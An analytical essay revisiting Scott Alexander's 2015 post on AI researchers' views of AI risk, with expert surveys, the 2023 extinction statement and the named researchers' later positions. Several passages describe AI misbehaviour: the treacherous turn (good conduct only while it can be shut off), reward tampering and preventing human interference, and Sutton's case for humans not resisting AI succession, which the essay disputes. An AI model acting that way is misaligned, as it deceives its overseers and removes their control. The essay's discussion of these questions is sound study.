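# Scott Alexander's 2015 post "AI Researchers On AI Risk" and how it aged

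## What did the post argue, and whom was it answering?

Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in May 2015. The post profiles twelve eminent figures in computing and artificial intelligence who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, feared what would follow, or both. Alexander was replying to articles from the preceding months that said the people who build AI had no such worries. He also argued that believers and sceptics disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

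Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs under a pen name, is not an AI researcher. When a commenter urged him to build a machine-learning model to get a feel for the difficulties, he answered that his programming skills "could fit in a thimble". So the post relies on what better-qualified people had said, and much of it is quotation.

### AI risk, superintelligence and takeoff

Alexander used "AI risk" to mean the danger that very capable AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction, as distinct from problems like lost jobs and biased software. The fear is of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly surpasses human performance in most or all intellectual work. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized the term in a 2014 book. Human-level AI, which can do roughly what people can do intellectually, would presumably come first, though researchers define it in different ways.

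The classic argument for expecting the second step to follow the first comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Many of the people in the post use the term "the singularity", a looser name for the time when technology advances beyond human control.

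In a follow-up on Slate Star Codex, Alexander described two speeds at which the explosion could happen. In a soft takeoff, AI would go from below human level to far above it over many decades. In a hard takeoff, the same climb would take perhaps days to months, too fast for people to correct mistakes along the way.

### The quarrel of early 2015

Three famous men had brought these ideas into the news. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an MIT symposium that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and asked for international regulation, as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking made essentially Good's argument, that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete,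 as reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Bill Gates expressed a more measured concern in January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *Scared of robots*, he said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well, and the worry would come a few decades later.

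The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks to humanity, published an open letter the same month. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge printed the text on 11 January as *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), with over 70 signatories. The letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its mild wording let people sign who agreed on little else. The prominent signatories listed by the Future of Life Institute under *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, and also Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists were quoting on the opposite side. Five of the ten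 living researchers on Alexander's list are there too. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, as Galef announced in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

Some journalists responded to the celebrities by interviewing AI researchers. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* appeared within days of Gates's remarks. Its writer spoke to LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up, and reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. In the magazine's March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted Bengio as saying that researchers feared the fear-mongering itself, because it might put off students and investors or lead a disturbed person to target researchers.

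The news site Fusion interviewed Andrew Ng, then building AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, for an article that Splinter now carries as *The case against killer robots*. Ng saw no realistic path from current software to software that turns evil, and compared working on the problem to combating overpopulation on Mars. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody could work on that productively now, and was more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, was blunter in Live Science, calling enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction", according to Polhemus's summary, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (2015).

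Alexander's post seems to have been prompted by Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, by Ramez Naam, a writer who had worked at Microsoft and managed AI researchers. Naam observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and then quoted four people who were: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. He quoted no researcher who was worried, though the four raised different objections. Ng doubted that anyone was on a path to sentient machines. Etzioni said the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", when an intelligent machine need not have a will of its own. Naam added that companies have good reason not to build a self-driving car that has opinions about where to drive or asks for a raise, because nobody wants to buy one.

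### The retreating objection and the list

Alexander opens by complaining that skeptics kept changing whose opinion counted. When he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were concerned, skeptics replied that such people might believe it, but "never real experts in the field". In the comments he added that anyone who dismisses worried AI researchers as biased, and everyone else who worries as ignorant, has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

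Alexander was a little unfair to Popular Science. His excerpt ends on a joke about researchers installing "self-destruct countdowns", but the sentences that follow it in the magazine are softer. They describe the researchers as at best "pondering the question", and panic and caution as differing only in degree, which is close to what Alexander argues later in his post. The Fusion article did mention a dissenter, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Alexander accused Naam of leaving out other opinions, and that criticism fits Naam's post well enough.

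Alexander limited his list to AI and machine learning researchers who were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists at big companies. They also had to have made several strong statements in favour of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Because of the "and/or", people could qualify if they expected superintelligence soon but did not especially fear it. Staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit devoted to the problem of AI risk, helped with the post.

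| Name | Position or field, as the post gave it | View that the post reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could end the species |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Self-improving machines are inevitable and dangerous, but early general AI will be safe |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, formerly Carnegie Mellon | Machines reach human level by 2040 and then succeed us |
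| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s; the serious risks start after that |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois | Advanced systems will tend to share certain drives, some of them dangerous |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics, Imperial College London | The step from human level to superintelligence could be very rapid |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | A singularity may come this century, among competing artificial agents |
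| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks, University of Lugano | An intelligence explosion within decades if trends hold; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning, University of Alberta | Human-level AI may well come within our lifetimes and will not be under our control |
| Andrew Davison | Robot vision, Imperial College London | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years; not "super-optimistic" about it |
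| Alan Turing | Founder of computer science | Thinking machines would soon outstrip us and at some stage take control |
| I. J. Good | Early computing and algorithms | The intelligence explosion |

Russell's entry gives the plainest warning, that capable systems whose values do not match ours could bring "perhaps even species-ending problems if the machines are more capable than humans". To those who thought the danger was centuries away, Russell pointed out that less than a day passed between Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and Leo Szilárd's idea for the neutron chain reaction. Legg focused more on planning ahead, concluding in a dissertation that if people "carefully prepare for this possibility in advance", they might avert disaster and also gain an age of prosperity.

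Sutton's entry does not fit easily under "worried". He wanted social, legal and political arrangements to make the transition go well, but warned against trying to enslave the machines, because "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He also thought conventional humans would "inevitably" matter less. Moravec goes further and welcomes intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. For Moravec and for Shanahan, whose book had yet to come out, Alexander quotes Amazon's book descriptions rather than the researchers' own words.

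### The agreement that Alexander claimed to find

Having produced a rival list, Alexander worried that it would suggest a field at war with itself. The second half of the post argues that the war was mostly imaginary. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Sceptics say that AI is nowhere near human level and that no obvious path leads there.
2. Sceptics say that demanding bans on AI research is foolish.
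3. The leading believers accept both points.
4. Sceptics and believers alike want a few bright people to start preliminary work.
5. So they disagree about when to start preparing, and not about when human-level AI will arrive.

Alexander had some evidence that the believers accepted the first point. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of MIRI, had both said they expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers surveyed in 2014 by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had compiled a table of such predictions. The latest date in it was his own, yet he was working on AI risk. The post asserts without evidence that the believers agree about bans. Musk, the loudest of them, had by then asked for regulation.

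For the fourth step Alexander quoted the sceptics themselves, commenting, "With enemies like these, who needs friends?" LeCun had called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", much as bioethics panels had formed before genetic engineering was in wide use. Horvitz had "fundamentally" denied that AI presented any great risks, days before Gates's warning, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. He thought that expecting current systems to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but he told the American broadcaster NPR that even a small chance of such outcomes made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

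He summed up with a joke that the sceptics and the believers want the same things but list them in a different order. Both want a couple of bright people on the problem and no panic or bans. Russell closed a chapter of a later book with the passage, as Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex in *Book Review: Human Compatible*.

The quotations support somewhat less agreement than the joke implies. LeCun was asking for ethics panels and guidelines, and added that there was "quite a bit of time". MIRI and Bostrom wanted technical and philosophical work on how to give a machine safe goals, and a person could easily favour the panels and think the technical work premature. The end of the argument is also weak, because if both camps already want a few people at work, they agree on when to start, and the remaining question is how much to do and how urgently. Alexander more or less says this a few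 paragraphs later, where he allows "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act".

Alexander also offered a respectable motive for the sceptics' tone. A researcher could think the long-term problem was real and still dread headlines about demons, because hype had hurt the field before. LeCun had written in 2013 that it had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", because funders cut budgets when the promises failed.

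### Hard takeoff and badly chosen goals

Alexander thought the differences over urgency depended mostly on hard takeoff. His follow-up explains how one might happen. A machine starts out equal to a person, then gets more processors, a perfect memory and everything in Wikipedia. It can already do a day's thinking in fifteen minutes. If it then studies computer science and improves its own program, each improvement helps it find the next, and it either reaches a natural plateau or becomes superintelligent almost at once.

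If takeoff is soft, Ng's attitude makes sense, because people will have years to work with human-level systems, will understand them far better than anyone did in 2015, and can fix what goes wrong. If takeoff is hard, the first human-level system becomes the first superintelligence before anyone has finished testing it, so only work done beforehand helps. The follow-up adds a second reason to distrust tests, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. As long as people can switch a machine off, its best way to cure cancer is to do medical research that they approve of. Once they can't, it has other ways to cure cancer, some of them fatal to us. Its good behaviour before that point is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

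Alexander was less sure that people should start safety research now than the post's tone suggests. In the follow-up he gave over 95 per cent confidence to each of three claims: that humanity will eventually build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first, that far more capable AI will follow, and that our survival will then depend on its goals. He gave only about 50 per cent to the claims that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore begin. Commenters objected to these claims too. Some said that Turing could not have done much for computer security in 1945 beyond advising people to lock up their punch cards. Alexander answered that the early work is philosophical and identifies problems that would affect almost any machine that learns from rewards, whatever its design.

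Below his list of researchers, Alexander also admitted that he saw "less evidence than I'd like" that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood hard takeoff, or any of the technical work on AI risk. The admission is awkward because the list is persuasive only if readers trust AI researchers' judgment, but it fits his narrower aim of showing that some experts were worried.

His example of the misunderstanding was Etzioni's point about autonomy, which he paraphrased, without naming Etzioni, as "smart computers won't create their own goals". (In Naam's quotation, the dystopian vision "assumes a smart computer will create its own goals".) Alexander replied in half a sentence that anyone who had read Bostrom "knows that this is exactly the problem". The reasoning is that a machine can do harm by very competently pursuing a goal that people gave it and specified badly, without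 inventing a wicked goal of its own. The follow-up's examples include a machine told to cure cancer, which might tamper with its own record of how much cancer it has cured, then seize the world's computers to store a bigger number. A machine told to bring peace might find that killing everyone is the surest method. Russell made the same point to a reporter that summer in TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015). He said that a program that turns everything into paper clips "lacks a background value structure" and that people go wrong in "thinking that there is only a threat if there is consciousness", which also answers Ng's doubts about sentience.

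Alexander's reply deals with only part of Etzioni's objection. If intelligence and autonomy are separable, people could build very capable systems and give them no standing goal and no freedom to act on one. Naam, in his remarks about self-driving cars, in effect predicted that customers would insist on such limits. Alexander's reply holds for machines that people set to pursue goals on their own, but neither he nor Naam tried to establish how many such machines people would choose to build.

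## Can a list of names show what AI researchers think?

Journalists had written that genuine AI researchers were not worried. One eminent researcher who was worried would have been enough to refute them, and Alexander named several. But a list of names can't show how common the worry was, because someone looking for worried researchers will find a dozen whether they make up 2 per cent of the field or 60. Alexander mostly claimed only that some eminent researchers were worried. He slipped into a claim about the whole field when he cited a survey as a sign that "most AI researchers" saw a good chance of having to worry about superintelligence within a generation or two.

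### Replies to the post

The Future of Life Institute, whose staff had helped with the post, recommended it on 24 May 2015. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), published on the institute's website, repeated Alexander's account of how much the two camps shared and concluded that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad" and that research into the risks is good. This claim about the whole field is based on the views of a dozen believers and a few sceptics.

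Some of Alexander's readers doubted that AI researchers' views were good evidence. The commenter who had urged him to build a machine-learning model compared AI researchers with astrophysicists, a surprising number of whom believe in past or present microbes on Mars. The commenter argued that people who are hopeful about such things are more likely to study them, so their hope is weak evidence for outsiders, and that believers in superintelligence may go into AI for the same reason. Alexander answered, as mentioned above, that anyone who rejects insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant has nobody left to trust. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups could be "untrustworthy for different reasons", and that nobody can be an expert on intelligence until someone can define it.

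Johnson's logic is sound, since the two complaints are compatible, but a reader who accepts both must also give up the reassurance from Ng and LeCun that the articles Alexander was answering had depended on. The Mars comparison also applies more widely than its author took it, because even a perfect random sample of AI researchers would consist of people who chose to work on AI. This is probably a better reason to doubt their predictions of when AI will arrive than to doubt their fears, since someone who expects AI to succeed soon has a motive to join the field, while someone who expects it to kill everyone has a motive to stay out.

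Katja Grace runs surveys of AI researchers at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), she wrote that a good collection of quotes can show that worry about AI "is no longer a fringe view", but that readers still don't know how many names there are in total, how prominent they are, or what decides which opinions get published. The page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the same problem as not knowing whether the people who speak publicly are "a loud minority" or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

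### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For the survey that Alexander cited, Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked people to suppose that such a machine existed and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full account.

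| Group | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
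| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Alexander reported figures from the bottom row as the views of "AI researchers" without saying who was in it. Two-thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The largest group had met to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad human-like abilities, and its members were the most likely to reply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who later ran his own survey, complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the only leading experts among the respondents were the 29 most-cited authors.

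The omission matters little for the dates, because the groups differ by only ten years. It matters more for the forecasts of what follows human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level AI, while the median most-cited author gave 50 per cent. Alexander misreported the first figure as the share of respondents who believed this would happen. The estimates of catastrophe, which he did not quote, differ most. The Greek and most-cited groups together averaged about 7 per cent, well under half the figure for the full sample.

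Alexander warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to respond, and he pointed readers to the steps Müller and Bostrom had taken to address this. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign in these that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but admitted that three answers were too few to settle the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". In 2017, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the sample had included people from "wackier subbranches of AI research".

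### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni tried to correct Bostrom by surveying more eminent researchers. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows a single question for Etzioni. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, then read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows (41 per cent) answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni presented this in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

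The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who was on Alexander's list, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the field's most worried members as unworried. The same reasoning would count Bostrom as unworried, because he also gave late dates. The results could equally have been reported under a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

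Dafoe and Russell had only thin evidence that researchers were worried. They said that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom had given at least a 15 per cent chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. That is about 15 people, and a "bad" outcome may fall far short of catastrophe. Etzioni answered that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had offered some, but his data were about when researchers expected superintelligence to arrive.

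### The AI Impacts surveys

By the time of this exchange, AI Impacts and its academic partners, including Dafoe, had asked a large group of ordinary researchers about the danger itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they could contact, 352 (21 per cent) responded. The question on outcomes closely followed Müller and Bostrom's, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability was 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome and 20 per cent for an "extremely good" one.

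The team now defined human-level AI more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years, by 2061. The team instead asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, and their answer was 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and the gap between them is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

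Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine may give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 per cent placed the problem among the most important in the field. Most thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, took the results to mean that many experts accepted the arguments but very few considered the matter an emergency, as he wrote on Slate Star Codex.

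Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 people who received a further question put public concern about AI risk down largely to misunderstandings of AI research. She suspected that researchers assume nobody should worry about something decades away, and so suppose that worried people must expect it soon. Even if her explanation is wrong, this result is compatible with the 5 per cent, though the two seem at odds, because a researcher can think most newspaper stories about killer robots are nonsense and still allow a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

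The team repeated the survey in 2022 and, on a much larger scale, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave, in which 2,778 of roughly 20,000 people answered, or 15 per cent. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

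In both waves the team also asked about extinction directly. In 2023 each person got one of three versions at random, the last of them new that year:

- The probability that advances in AI will wipe out humanity, or strip it of power just as drastically and for good, had a median of 5 per cent.
- The probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result had a median of 10 per cent.
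- The first version with a limit of 100 years had a median of 5 per cent.

These answers are inconsistent, because the second figure should not exceed the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. People seem to find a disaster more likely when the question supplies a cause. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. They suggest that AI researchers may be less influenced by wording because they are used to numbers.

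Perhaps people write "5 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace replies that a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would naturally enter 0 or 1. This is persuasive for the tiniest estimates, but less so for people who mean 1 or 2 per cent. Grace also concedes that some respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction, since the questions cover permanent disempowerment too.

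### The researchers who did not answer

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results are skewed by an amount that can't be determined from the answers, an error called non-response bias. For 2016, Grace counted 355 people who answered the question on outcomes, a few more than the published total of respondents. About 1,279 of the 1,634 researchers did not answer it.

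Suppose a researcher counts as worried if he or she gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half of the 355 who answered, or about 178 people, were worried. If the 1,279 who didn't answer had the same views, half of all 1,634 were worried. If they were only half as likely to be worried, a quarter of them, or about 320, were, which brings the total to 498, or 30 per cent. If none of them were worried, the share falls to 11 per cent.

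So the claim that researchers in general worry depends heavily on what we assume about people who said nothing. Even the harshest assumption leaves 178 published researchers from two conferences who worry, more than the handful Alexander needed to show that some do.

The harshest assumption is also hard to believe. The invitation mentioned progress in the field and a payment but not extinction, so few people could have declined because they thought the danger silly. Grace and colleagues compared those who answered with a random sample of those who did not and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, though they could not compare opinions. In 2023, about 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, so the questions on extinction did not drive many away.

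AI Impacts has a better way to check whether worried people were more likely to answer the survey. Among respondents in 2023 who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or something similar was also 5 per cent, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the result. The check is less useful for assessing the effect of people who, like Dreyfus, might refuse because they find the topic absurd. From a tiny informal poll, Grace guesses that opinions of some kind could explain about a tenth of refusals. Even if all of those people put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance in 2023 would drop only from 58 to 53 per cent.

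### Surveys with other samples

Other surveys show how much the results depend on who is asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which 524 of 2,652 took part. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, the lowest in any survey of this design. Grace and colleagues also summarise a 2022 survey of computational linguists. Only about 5 per cent replied, and 36 per cent of those who did thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 per cent were pessimistic.

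The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long forecasting exercise in 2022, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent. AI researchers know the technology better but have no special record of forecasting, and the gap is a fair reason to treat their 5 per cent as opinion rather than a measurement of the danger.

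At the other extreme, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50 per cent before the event, ten times the researchers' median. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but people who attend such an event are plainly not typical.

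Some recent expert surveys addressed different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts to find out why estimates range from effectively zero, in LeCun's case, to 99 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A sample of that size can help explain the disagreement, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. A larger sample isn't necessarily representative either. O'Donovan and colleagues reached about 4,000 AI researchers in a 2025 survey, but only 4 per cent of those invited responded,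 according to AI Impacts.

### Whether the typical estimate moved

Some specialists were worried about AI before any of these surveys. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from about 1972, in which the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

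In the years after Alexander's post, four surveys used nearly the same question about outcomes. The 2019 survey used a slightly looser definition of human-level AI than the others, covering "every or almost every task".

| Survey | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
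| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

Researchers' typical estimate of the chance of disaster hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, their forecast date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome had already fallen from 20 to 10 per cent by 2022. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. But the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, the same period in which many famous researchers signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk. Researchers also disagreed about slowing down, with 35 per cent saying slower progress would make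 them most optimistic and 39 per cent saying faster progress would.

The biggest changes were in who was speaking and how forcefully. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent estimates from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date. These are striking figures from well-placed people, but, like the examples in Alexander's post, they are a list of names.

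It is unknown whether the typical researcher has followed them since 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 promised the results "soon", but its blog lists none. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, and still used human answers from the 2023 survey.

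## Where did the researchers it named, and other leading figures, come to stand?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred people signed it by name, so unlike anonymous surveys, it shows what particular researchers came to think.

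The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice concern about the worst dangers. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many took them seriously, so that researchers would know their colleagues were worried and that those colleagues knew this about each other. Stuart Russell had described this problem years earlier, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015. He wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

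The statement is a single sentence, a format suggested by David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, because a longer letter gives people more to disagree with. It doesn't ask for a law, a pause or a research budget. Over a hundred professors of AI signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bill Gates also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

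The 2023 statement is better evidence than Alexander's list. He gathered remarks on several different questions, whereas the 2023 signatories all agreed to the same words, and the Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

### Alexander's ten

Four of the ten living researchers on the 2015 list signed: Russell, David McAllester, Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro. The other six do not appear among the names on the Center's page as it stood in October 2024. That page had a button for showing more names, so some of the six may have signed too. (The Hutter who does appear is Frank, a machine-learning professor at Freiburg, and not Marcus.)

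| Researcher | In the 2015 post | Later position, with date | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Possibly "species-ending" problems | Extinction risk a global priority (2023) | Yes |
| David McAllester | Self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous" | Extinction risk a global priority (2023) | Yes |
| Hans Moravec | Robots will be our heirs | — | Not shown |
| Shane Legg | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, serious risks afterwards | Even chance by 2028 of a machine that does the mental tasks people typically do (2023) | Yes |
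| Steve Omohundro | Advanced systems will share some dangerous drives | Safety requires mathematical proof (2023) | Yes |
| Murray Shanahan | Both an existential threat and an opportunity | A chatbot that only role-plays a survival instinct can still do harm (2023) | Not shown |
| Marcus Hutter | A society of competing artificial agents | Advanced agents may seize control of their own rewards (2022) | Not shown |
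| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Intelligence explosion within decades | A pause is futile (2023) | Not shown |
| Richard Sutton | Human-level AI in our lifetimes, outside our control | Human-level AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years (2026) | Not shown |
| Andrew Davison | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years | — | Not shown |

A missing signature is poor evidence of dissent, as Marcus Hutter's case shows. In 2022 he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne published an article in AI Magazine about machines that learn their goal from rewards. Suppose such a machine sees a number on a screen that goes up when people are pleased with it. It can't tell from the data whether its goal is to please people or to raise the number, so it has reason to tamper with the screen to find out. If tampering brings more reward, the machine has reason to keep people from ever interfering again, and the three argued that,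 on certain assumptions, this ends in catastrophe. Osborne signed the statement and Hutter apparently didn't, though their article is far more alarming than the passage Alexander quoted from Hutter.

Still, the 2015 entries for the four who signed described danger as something to work on. Alexander had joined his criteria with "and/or", and most of the others had qualified only by expecting superintelligence within a lifetime or so. That mattered little in 2015, because the journalists he was answering treated the whole subject as fantasy, and anyone who took superintelligence seriously was about as good a counterexample, whether they welcomed or dreaded it. By 2023 the argument was about whether to be alarmed, and the people on his list disagreed about that.

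### Sutton and Schmidhuber

Sutton is the clearest case. In 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession", in which he urged people to prepare for machines to take over from them, and not to resist. He set out the reasoning in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government and no agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
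3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He thinks we can choose how to feel about this, and that we might regard the machines as our offspring and take pride in them.

Russell could accept most of these steps. The last is close to what Turing and Good had said, and the first helps explain why nobody may be able to stop a dangerous project. But the steps predict an outcome without giving a reason to like it. The comparison with offspring is meant to supply one, and it seems to me the weakest part of the argument. Parents are usually content for their children to outlive them because the children share much of what their parents care about and don't kill them. The people worried about AI risk are asking whether machines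 would resemble children in those respects.

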